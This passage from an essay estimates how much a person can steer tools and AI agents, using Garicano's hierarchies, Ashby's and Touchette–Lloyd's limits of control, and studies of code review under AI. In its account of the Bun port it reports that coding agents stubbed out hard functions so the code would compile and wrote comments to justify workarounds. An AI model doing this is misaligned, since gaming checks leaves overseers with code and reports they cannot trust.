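Luis Garicano's model from 2000 deals with the limited time of people who know a lot. Production workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who has learned to solve rarer ones. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, give the limit on her time as

1 ≥ hn(1 − F(z))

Here n is the number of workers, F(z) is the share of problems they can solve themselves, and h is the time she spends on each problem they pass up to her, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem.

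Suppose each worker at a help desk receives 40 problems in a 40-hour week and solves 90 percent of them. The other four go to a manager, who spends half an hour on each. Each worker therefore uses two hours of the manager's week, so one manager can support 20 workers, who together receive 800 problems a week. The table shows how these numbers change with the workers' skill and the time the manager spends on each problem.

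| Problems workers solve | Manager's time per question | Workers supported | Customers a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 min | 10 | 400 |
| 90% | 30 min | 20 | 800 |
| 95% | 30 min | 40 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 15 min | 40 | 1,600 |

A second layer lets the best expert support more workers. If the manager in the second row solves three-quarters of the 80 problems she receives each week, she passes 20 to a director. Those problems take the director ten hours at half an hour each, so the director can support four managers and 80 workers. The desk now serves 3,200 customers a week, and the director sees only 80 of their problems.

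This calculation assumes the manager is busy every minute of the week. Because problems arrive unevenly, she would soon have a growing queue, so a real manager would support fewer than 20 workers. The model also assumes that workers know when they are stuck. If some confidently give wrong answers, the manager has to check their work. Spending three minutes checking each of a worker's 40 problems adds another two hours per worker, which cuts the number she can support from 20 to 10.

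Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, fitted a model of this kind to data on American lawyers. They estimate that hierarchy raises the industry's output by at least 30 percent. This is a substantial gain from organizing people differently, but lawyers could still do much of their work without it.

### The burden of knowledge

Hierarchies reduce how much each person has to learn, and this may matter more as knowledge accumulates. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, Jones (2008) starts from the fact that everyone is born knowing almost nothing and absorbs information at a limited rate. As a field grows, newcomers have to study longer or specialize, and specialists need teammates. For example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor designed the architecture of the first microprocessor but needed Federico Faggin to turn it into a working chip.

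Jones tested this idea on American patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years a decade, though he found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and that quarter wasn't a random sample. Inventors working alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents, which he reads as a 6 percent increase in specialization per decade.

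Differences between fields fit the idea too. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors and patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41, but inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about age 29. People in fields with more to learn seem to have narrowed their expertise instead of studying longer.

A study quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2018) estimates that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort at the same rate to sustain steady growth. The burden of knowledge may be part of the reason, but researchers may also have already found the easiest ideas. Jones notes that the two would affect growth in similar ways.

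### Small and large teams in science

If research increasingly needs teams, it matters whether teams do the same kind of work as individuals. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, compared papers, patents and software by a disruption index:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's disruption score, D, is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. If these are 7, 3 and 10, D is 0.2. A high score suggests that the paper replaced earlier work, and a negative score suggests that it developed that work. Larger teams' papers got more citations but lower disruption scores. The finding, published in *Nature* in 2019, became one of the most cited about scientific teams.

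In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) argued that larger teams appear less disruptive mostly because of how the disruption index, D, works. Larger teams cite more references, and a later paper is more likely to cite at least one reference from a longer list, which lowers D. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size. It also rose on their own measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. This measure was better than D at identifying prize-winning papers.

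Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, using as an example a Nobel Prize-winning paper from 1995. That paper reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, in sodium atoms, soon after another team had made one in rubidium. Its D is −0.55, which fits a paper that extended earlier work, but the new measure gives +0.61 because of its obscure references. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can't produce a negative score, so a long tail of such references pulls the average up. Among 9.4 million articles, Lin and colleagues found that teams were more likely than single authors to fall in the bottom 5 percent of D, even when their reference lists were equally long.

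The objection to the new measure is convincing, but the 5 percent result doesn't fully support the original claim. It shows that large teams produce more work that strongly develops earlier ideas, but they could still produce as much disruptive work as small teams. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, report that counting only five years of citations can reverse the pattern, because the influence of small teams may take a decade or more to appear.

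None of these scores measures output per person. According to Huang and Xie, Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, and comparable papers have 2.22. The extra authors may well be worth having, but this doesn't show that each achieves more than they would in a smaller team.

### Ten minutes on somebody else's problem

Factored cognition is the idea of dividing a hard question into parts that people can answer without knowing the rest, unlike scientists on a team, who usually know what the project is about. The research organization Ought studied it partly because, if it works, groups of AI systems could divide difficult work the same way.

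From September to November 2018, 103 programmers took turns on mathematical programming puzzles that would each take one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for someone who had never seen the problem. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports that the programmers solved four of the 40 puzzles they started, in 48 hours of total work. That is an average of 72 minutes per puzzle started, within the range for one person, but some puzzles got very little time.

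One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. He made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the rest. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because nobody found a mistake in a single line of code. Goldhaber and Evans caution that the players were inexperienced and might have learned to divide the work better. They also acknowledge that they did not rigorously compare the players with people working alone.

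Judging an argument worked better than writing a program when the task was split among people. Ought (2020) gave people short, structured arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews. Each person saw one step of the argument but not the review. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling whether it was true. Evaluations that also covered the supporting steps were more accurate, because arguments for false claims tended to contain an implausible step that someone could spot without seeing the rest. But the experimenters had already split the arguments into steps, which is the part the relay players found hard.

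### Prices, standards and published results

Millions of people cooperate without sharing documents or knowing one another's names. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whose work Becker and Murphy draw on, explained in 1945 how prices make this possible. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin goes up, and canners all over the world use less tin without knowing about the mine. A price that could settle at any of 1,000 equally likely levels carries about ten bits of information, roughly what a good typist produces in a second.

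The message can be this short because the canner already knows her business, including which products could do without tin. But she can't learn from the price how to design a can from another metal, and the price may not reflect harm to people outside the sale, such as those who breathe a smelter's smoke.

A standard replaces many separate agreements with one. If 50 shipping companies each had to agree on a container size with each of 50 ports, they would need 2,500 agreements. With a standard size, each company and port only has to decide to adopt it, which takes 100 decisions. A committee still has to negotiate the standard, and changing it later is difficult because so many people depend on it.

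Publication lets people use a result without contacting whoever found it. Sailors used logarithm tables for centuries without being able to derive them. But publication saves the author's time more than the reader's. More than a million papers a year enter PubMed, a database of medical research, and reading just a 200-word abstract of each would take one person about seven years of full-time work. Easy publication therefore adds to the burden that Jones describes.

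### Which problems divide well

A problem divides well if its parts have little effect on one another and other people can easily check the results. In the search for large prime numbers, thousands of volunteers test different candidates on their own computers, and none needs to know what the others are doing. Adding a thousand numbers divides less well. If 500 people add pairs of numbers, then pairs of totals, the job takes ten rounds instead of 999 additions, so 500 people finish only about 100 times faster than one person would.

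Problems are harder to divide when the difficulty lies in how the parts fit together. Suppose a contract has 20 clauses, each sensible on its own, and two of them contradict each other. Twenty lawyers who each read one clause will never notice. Giving every pair of clauses to a different lawyer would take 190 lawyers, and giving out every set of three, to find conflicts among three clauses, would take 1,140. One lawyer who has read the whole contract may notice either kind of conflict. She can't hold 20 clauses in working memory, but she can reduce them to a few chunks, such as who pays and who bears the risk, and see that they don't fit.

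Some large problems can be divided among many people but still need someone who understands how the parts fit together. About 100 mathematicians classified the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, in more than 10,000 pages written over several decades. Different people could work on different cases of the proof, but somebody had to know whether the cases covered everything. Daniel Gorenstein, who had planned much of the work, announced in 1983 that it was complete. One case turned out to rest on an unfinished manuscript, and in 2004 Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published about 1,200 more pages to fill the gap.

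## Whether bits per second measure the power to steer tools

A director who says "Sell the Ohio plant" transmits about 19 bits, at one bit per character, and several hundred people may lose their jobs. So a person can exert a lot of control through a slow channel. Someone could accept the figure of ten bits per second and still deny that it measures a person's power over her tools. If a few bits were enough to direct any tool, premise 1 would be true but would not support a limit on what tools can add to thinking.

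### Bits sent, outcomes excluded and value

Suppose pressing a button opens 20 doors and releasing it closes them all. The person at the button sends one bit. Twenty doors have about a million possible arrangements (2²⁰), so her one bit seems to have excluded all but one of them.

A reader's comment on *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer dr_s, uses a similar button to explain why the person pressing it doesn't deserve all the credit. Whoever wired the button had already narrowed the possible arrangements by 19 bits, leaving only all open and all closed, and pressing it adds one more bit.

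Neither number measures how much the information is worth. If a prize is behind one of two doors, a tip about which door it is carries one bit. Compared with guessing, that tip is worth $5 on average if the prize is $10, and $5 million if the prize is $10 million.

Steering capacity is how far an agent can narrow the range of outcomes toward those it wants. Suppose 1,024 outcomes are equally likely and a woman would be happy with any of four. If she can guarantee one of the four, she has steered by log₂(1,024/4), or 8 bits. If she always gets the same outcome and hates it, she has excluded 1,023 outcomes but hasn't steered at all. The number depends on how finely the outcomes are divided, so it is useful only for comparing agents who face the same list of outcomes.

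### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby, who proposed the intelligence amplifier, also worked out how many different responses a controller needs. His law of requisite variety dates from the same year, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, which one can measure as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. D stands for the disturbances, R for the controller's responses and E for the outcomes that remain. K is buffering, the variety that disappears even if the controller does not respond.

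Suppose the weather cools a room by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, which makes eight possible disturbances, or 3 bits of variety. The heater has 2 bits, with four settings that add 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees. With the best setting, the room ends up either on target or one degree too cold, so one bit of variety remains, as the law predicts. Thicker walls that kept the loss between 0 and 3 degrees would remove that bit by buffering. A heater with four settings one degree apart could then cancel every disturbance.

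The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances gives different outcomes, unless buffering makes the outcomes the same. A popular version leaves out the buffering term, K, and claims that a controller always needs as much variety as its surroundings. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this version with the example of a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment.

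Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to miss good options. The criticism is fair, since the law follows from counting and no experiment could refute it. Whether a particular tool meets the law's assumption is an empirical question, and many tools don't, because they are designed to give the same result under different conditions.

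### What feedback can add

Touchette and Lloyd reached a related limit using entropy. They compare open-loop control, in which the controller acts without looking at the system, with closed-loop control, in which it looks first. A timer that turns on a porch light at six is open-loop, while a sensor that turns it on at dusk is closed-loop. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, published in 2000, they prove that

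ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

Here ΔH(closed) is the entropy a controller removes with feedback, ΔH(open) is the most entropy any controller could remove without observing the system, and I is the information the controller gathers about the system.

Their smallest example is a system with two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or reverse it. A lamp in another room is such a system if it is equally likely to be on or off and a single button reverses it. A woman who wants the lamp off gains nothing by pressing the button without looking, because the lamp is still as likely to be on as off. If she looks first, she gathers one bit of information and presses only when the lamp is on, which removes the whole bit of uncertainty.

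If she looks through a dirty window and misjudges the lamp one time in ten, she gathers 0.53 bits. The lamp then ends up on one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so she has again removed exactly as much uncertainty as she gathered information, 0.53 bits. With a separate "off" button, she wouldn't need to look, because that button leaves the lamp off whether it was on or off before.

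The common summary of the theorem, that each bit of observation adds at most one bit of control, is true only if the open-loop term is defined carefully. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd define it as the largest entropy reduction that a controller can achieve without observation, starting from any distribution, not just the one it actually faces.

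The difference can be large. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of 2,048 pigeonholes, half in the east wing of a building and half in the west, so its position has 11 bits of entropy. A clerk can run one of two machines, one for each wing, which brings anything in that wing to the front desk. If he picks a machine blindly, the parcel reaches the desk half the time and otherwise stays in one of 1,024 pigeonholes. That leaves 6 bits of entropy, so he has removed 5.

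If someone tells the clerk which wing the parcel is in, he removes all 11 bits, so one bit of information gives him six extra bits of control. The theorem still holds, because a blind clerk could remove 10 bits if the parcel were always in the wing his machine served, and adding the one bit of information gives 11.

The value of a bit can also depend on what the controller already knows. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, describes a game in which a computer picks five random binary digits and a player enters five of her own. The computer outputs five zeros if the strings match and its own string if they don't. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. With the best blind guess, the output has an entropy of 4.94 bits. The same calculation gives 2.8 bits if she sees four of the digits and zero if she sees all five. The last digit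 therefore removes far more uncertainty than any of the others. A player who saw all five digits but always flipped every one before entering them would remove no uncertainty.

Entropy measures only how predictable an outcome is. A lamp that always ends up on is as predictable as one that always ends up off, so the theorem doesn't show whether the woman gets what she wants. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg suggested in 2013 how to extend the result to more general costs.

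For some systems, bits per second is the right measure. Touchette and Lloyd consider chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. If uncertainty doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller has to gather at least one bit per step to keep it from growing. If the uncertainty doubled 20 times a second, the controller would need at least 20 bits per second. A person who can use only ten couldn't hold such a system steady by hand, however well she understood it.

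### How much one observation can unlock

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked a similar question in *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?* He counts bits of optimization by how much one could learn about an agent's goal from the outcome. A painter who can paint a fence any of eight colors, and always uses the color the customer ordered, applies three bits. Wentworth conjectured that seeing n more bits lets an agent apply at most n more bits of optimization.

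Wentworth then found a counterexample. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a system that accepts a message of a million bits. Someone who has seen the password can send all million bits, while someone who hasn't has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it and so gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. Each bit of the password she learns doubles her chance of guessing the rest, so Wentworth suggested that the benefit of observation grows roughly exponentially with the number of bits observed. He left the exact upper limit open.

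The counterexample doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's upper limit, because their open-loop term includes starting distributions in which the password never varies. In that case, a person who always typed that password could overwrite a million random digits without looking, so the upper limit is a million bits plus 50.

In his reply, dr_s agrees that one bit can unlock any amount of optimization, but only in a world already set up to allow it. His model is a string of bits that changes by fixed rules without losing information. In one version, each instruction specifies four positions in the string. With 1,024 positions, each takes 10 bits to specify, so an instruction takes 40. Controlling 100 bits this way takes 4,000 bits of knowledge about the rules. If the same instruction repeats along the string, 47 bits are enough, with 40 for the starting positions and 7 for the number of repetitions.

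One reader objected that a stolen password for a rich player's account in an online game is useless to a thief who knows nothing about the game, so the thief's power comes from the password together with what he already knew. dr_s accepts that such knowledge matters, but doubts that it must always exceed the control it gives, because regular rules take little information to describe.

The bits per second a person produces while giving an instruction are a poor guide to the instruction's effect, because they leave out what she learned in earlier years and what other people built. She may need only seconds to type a password, but someone had to build the system it opens, and she had to learn what to do with that system.

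### "Book the usual hotel"

Shared knowledge also shortens instructions, as Jiang points out. Suppose a city has 1,000 hotels, each with eight kinds of room, and a traveler has four payment cards. If all the combinations are equally likely, a new assistant needs 10 bits for the hotel, 3 for the room and 2 for the card, or 15 in all.

An assistant who has worked for her for years knows that she wants the same combination on nine trips out of ten. Telling the assistant whether a trip is one of those nine takes 0.47 bits on average, and specifying the tenth takes up to 15 more. The average is therefore at most about 2 bits per booking.

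The assistant supplies the other 13 bits. Some came from the traveler's earlier bookings and complaints, and others may come from what travelers in general prefer, which she never had to explain. A tool can therefore have much more information about what someone wants than that person has ever given it.

These extra bits help her only if the assistant's model of her is right. Suppose she has changed jobs and her new office is across town. "The usual hotel" still excludes 999 hotels, but the one that remains is now an hour from her work. The assistant has narrowed the outcomes as much as before, but to one she doesn't want. A new assistant would have had to ask which hotel she meant, whereas the experienced one sees no reason to.

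Conant and Ashby argued that a brain has to form a model of its environment to be a successful and efficient regulator. By extension, a tool that works from short instructions needs to keep an up-to-date model of its user.

### Choosing, specifying and checking

To direct a tool, a person has to choose a goal, specify it well enough for the tool to act on, and check whether the result is what she wanted. A low processing rate affects each of these tasks differently.

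Specifying comes closest to what bits per second measure. A person who supplies ten bits per second needs at least 100 seconds to give a tool 1,000 bits that it can't predict. Shared context can cut this time sharply, as with the hotel.

Choosing can be very fast if any choice will do. Zheng and Meister use the example of Twenty Questions, in which a player takes a few seconds to think of one of about a million things, a choice of about 20 bits. Choosing well takes longer because it requires evidence. Picking one of 16 job candidates is a choice of only 4 bits, but if each has a ten-page file with 300 words on a page, reading the files takes almost three and a half hours. A faster way to announce the choice would save almost none of that time. Reading speed limits the person choosing, and so does the number of candidates she can compare at once.

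A person checking a tool's work often takes in much more information than they send back in corrections. Ashby's *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) relates his law of requisite variety to Shannon's theorem that a channel carrying corrections can remove no more error than its capacity allows.

Suppose a tool writes 1,000 lines of text, and each line independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The pattern of errors has an entropy of about 81 bits. At ten bits per second, someone who already knew where the errors were could point them all out in about eight seconds. Finding them requires reading the whole text, which takes 42 minutes at ten words a line.

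A good test can shorten this work by reducing a long result to a short answer. A shopkeeper who counts the cash in the till doesn't have to reread every receipt if the total is right. But somebody has to design the test, and it finds only the errors that affect what it measures.

Bits per second are therefore a good measure of how fast a person can specify what a tool can't predict. They also help estimate how long she needs to read evidence or results, but they don't measure how much her choices matter.

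### A thermostat, a director and an unread program

A thermostat that can switch the heating on or off once a minute conveys at most one bit per minute, which is 1/600 of a person's ten bits per second. Yet it can keep a room near 20 degrees Celsius all winter, because the room's temperature changes slowly, the walls absorb many small disturbances, and heating always pushes the temperature the same way. A device limited to the same rate could not balance a broomstick on its end, because the broomstick would fall before the next correction.

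The person who sets the thermostat does even less. Choosing one of 32 settings takes 5 bits, and over 180 days the device makes about 259,000 choices between on and off for her. Her low rate hardly limits her here, because the goal is a single number and she can easily notice if she feels cold.

A company director's instructions are short too, but her goals and results are much harder to judge. Suppose she makes 20 decisions a day, each among 16 equally likely options. Her decisions then carry 80 bits, which she could transmit in eight seconds at ten bits per second. The rest of her day goes to reading, listening and thinking, so a faster connection between her brain and her computer would add very little to her power.

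Her staff also do much of the steering, since they choose which 16 options to show her and fill in the details after she decides. If they leave out the best plan because it would close their own department, she may choose the best option they show her and still get a poor outcome. Her low rate matters most when she wants to check what they left out, since she can't read everything they read.

In the last case, a user asks an AI for a program and clicks "accept" in a second without reading it. Her request is 50 words long, or about 250 bits, and the program has 2,000 lines. At eight words a line, the program would take her 67 minutes to read, even if she read code as fast as ordinary prose.

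That click carries at most one bit, and none if she accepts every program, because then it doesn't depend on the program. After sending the request, she is like the woman who presses the lamp's button without looking. She may still get exactly what she wanted, but only if the AI correctly fills in everything her 250 bits left out.

She can regain some control without reading the code. Suppose the program adds up invoices, and she tries it on ten whose totals she already knows. If each test would catch half of the faulty programs that had passed the earlier ones, only one faulty program in 1,024 would pass all ten. The tests take a few minutes, but they wouldn't reveal a program that adds up the invoices correctly and also sends copies of them to a stranger.

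## What happens when people direct fast AI agents

Software development is a good place to see how much work one person can direct, because AI agents already write a lot of code and most steps leave a dated record. A developer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request. Colleagues can review it before someone merges it into the program. If people have to read everything the agents write, their reading speed should limit how fast output can grow.

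### Developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomized trial by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. Experienced developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Over 246 tasks, developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The researchers labeled screen recordings to separate the time developers spent waiting for AI output, reading it and cleaning it up. A faster model would shorten the wait but not the time spent reading or cleaning up.

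That result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) published raw results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR believes the true gain is probably larger but calls its own data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20, a tenfold speedup.

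Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their time hard to record. An agent might run for an hour on a task that takes only ten minutes of its user's attention to specify and check. Those ten minutes matter more than the hour for premise 3, that tools only partly get around the limits on human thought.

### How one company doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers twelve months to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate what would have happened anyway.

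The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold rise to AI use and the rest to a company-wide trend. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, which makes it a favorable case. The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

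The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company kept up by changing how it reviewed pull requests.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by any person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

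By these figures, the number of pull requests that got a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39), only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If the company had required comments on 39 percent of pull requests and reviewers had worked at the same pace, the total number of pull requests could have grown only about 1.7-fold. Human attention limited how much code people reviewed carefully, but not how much the company merged.

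Waiting times show the same thing. He and colleagues measured how long pull requests took from first commit to merge. Among those that got a written human comment, the threshold for the slowest tenth rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. Among all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell because fewer of them were carefully reviewed.

Less reading didn't cause an obvious collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, a merged change fell slightly. But developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain.

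### Review at other organizations

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that human reviewers at 224 organizations now write fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not the code shows signs of AI use. Reviewers may be paying less attention to all code, though some of the code without such signs probably came from AI too. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, finds that 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI got no review or comment from anyone else.

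Studies disagree about whether AI-written code takes longer to merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's, and suggests that the agents' pull requests may be narrower in scope. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge. Both results can be true if agents get easier tasks but their code takes longer to check than a person's code of the same length.

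### From written code to released software

Merged code still has to reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They tracked several measures of output, including commits (saved sets of related changes) and releases (packaged versions for users).

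The headline figures, a 180 percent rise in commits and a 30 percent rise in releases, cover different tools. The commit figure includes agents that work on their own, which can't publish releases. This table excludes those agents. It shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for tools that complete code as the developer types and for agents that work alongside the developer.

| Measure | Code completion | Agents alongside | Sum |
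|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 970% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 145% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 66% | 77% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 39% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The choice of sample may explain part of the drop between commits and releases. The figure for releases covers only developers who had made one shortly before adopting the tool, and they are probably more active than average. The most active quarter of developers gained less from AI. Code completion raised their commits by 21 percent, and agents alongside added another 62 percentage points. That total of 83 percent is still well above the 30 percent increase in releases, so the sample can't explain the whole drop. Releases also vary in size, so a team that publishes every Friday could put twice as much in each release without making more of them.

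Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which AI output at one stage needs human effort at the next. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, written σ, is 0.25. At σ = 0 extra code is useless without extra human effort, like left shoes without right ones. In a model of this kind with a single stage, unlimited AI output can multiply the result by at most

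(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of costs that originally went on the part AI takes over. At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − s), the same form as the ceiling in Amdahl's law. If s is one half, the ceiling is 2 at σ = 0.5 but only 1.26 at σ = 0.25.

Demirer and colleagues fitted this estimate to the drop between lines and commits that it is meant to explain, so it doesn't independently confirm that people are the bottleneck. Wordier code would also produce such a drop, even if nobody had to wait for a reviewer.

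### Half a million lines in eleven days

A person can direct the writing of far more code than she can read if something else checks it. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept crashing it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time as they ported 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has a stake in how the port is seen. Willison (2026) provides some outside evidence that the port is in use. He found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

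Sumner could not have read all the code. The Zig code has about 18.7 million characters, assuming 35 a line. Reading it once at 20 characters a second, the speed for ordinary prose, would take 260 hours, or nearly 24 hours a day for 11 days. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines and would take another 379 hours. Code is usually harder to follow than prose, so the real times would be longer. The agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute at their peak, about 38 times as fast as he could have read them.

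He did read some of it. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should translate into Rust, read over the resulting guide, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Later he compared a lot of the old and new code side by side. For the rest he relied on three kinds of check:

- The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, found about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix.
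- For each change, two further copies of Claude looked for faults. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.
- Bun's existing tests ran unchanged on the new version, because they were in a third language, TypeScript. On Linux alone, Bun counts 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million separate checks.

When something kept going wrong, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. At one point the agents were replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins so that the code would compile, and writing long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

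The new version passed every test before Sumner merged it, but users and developers later found 19 faults that the port had introduced. In one, a line both updated a list of files and checked the result. Zig ran that line in every version of the program, but Rust left it out of the version that users get, so the list no longer changed. The line looked almost the same in both languages, and it worked in the version developers use for testing. Bun has fixed all 19 faults, but there may be others.

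Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. At 230 working days each, that is 690 days of work, about 63 times his 11 days. The comparison relies on his guess and leaves out about $165,000 of computing at list prices and the years people had put into writing the tests. The old program and its tests already specified nearly everything the new one should do. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the first full draft in about two days, so most of the 11 days went on making the code compile and pass the tests.

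Most work doesn't start with such a complete answer key. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. That figure counts a quick yes or no the same as an hour of repairs, so it doesn't show how many agents a person can direct. Suppose each task keeps an agent busy for six hours, half the tasks need one intervention, and the requests arrive evenly. One person can then keep up with 72 agents if each intervention takes ten minutes, but only 12 if each takes an hour.

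### Why more code doesn't mean as much more software

Slow review is one possible reason output has grown less than coding activity. The others are weak demand for new software, poor code, and organizations that are slow to change their habits and rules. The evidence for slow review comes mainly from a study by He and colleagues, which found that overall waiting times fell once more pull requests skipped careful review. One would expect this if review was the slow stage, though the study wasn't an experiment.

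Weak demand could explain what happened in app stores, though it can't easily explain a queue inside a company. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. A growing share of new apps didn't attract even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may be slow to discover them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. A store could find out by featuring a random selection of new apps. If people tried them and soon stopped using them, quality would be the more likely problem.

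He and colleagues tested code quality more directly. In the seven days after an AI-written pull request was merged, the developer who submitted it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than after other pull requests, and 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The similar increases suggest that these developers were busier in general rather than mostly repairing bad code. The seven-day window is too short to catch faults that take months to appear.

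The evidence on whether slow organizations limit the gains from AI is mixed. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer first used AI and took about nine months to double. People and teams may have needed time to change how they worked, but the models also improved during those months. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks saw their gains rise sharply only after a much better model, Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025. This suggests that better models mattered more than learning. He and colleagues could not separate the two, because a made-up release date in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

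Some of the remaining human work may not need human judgment. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* quotes Demirer's view that some bottlenecks are mechanical tasks that people do only because AI is still bad at them. Better AI would remove those bottlenecks without anyone thinking faster. To measure how much human attention limits output, a company could give extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams, keep its review standards fixed, and see whether those teams released more software.

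## The speed limits of language-model agents that use tools

The calculation used to estimate a typist's output at ten bits per second also works for a language model. At 100 tokens per second, four characters per token and one bit per character, a model writes 400 bits per second, forty times the typist's rate. This supports premise 4, that an AI's core reasoner lacks the human limit, but only for writing speed. Reading, memory and waiting need separate measurements.

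### Writing speed

Published writing speeds range from about 50 to 1,000 tokens a second, compared with the 100 assumed earlier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that the model writes up to 750 tokens a second in this mode, which OpenAI launched for a small group of customers. If that is 14 times the standard speed, the standard speed is about 54 tokens a second.

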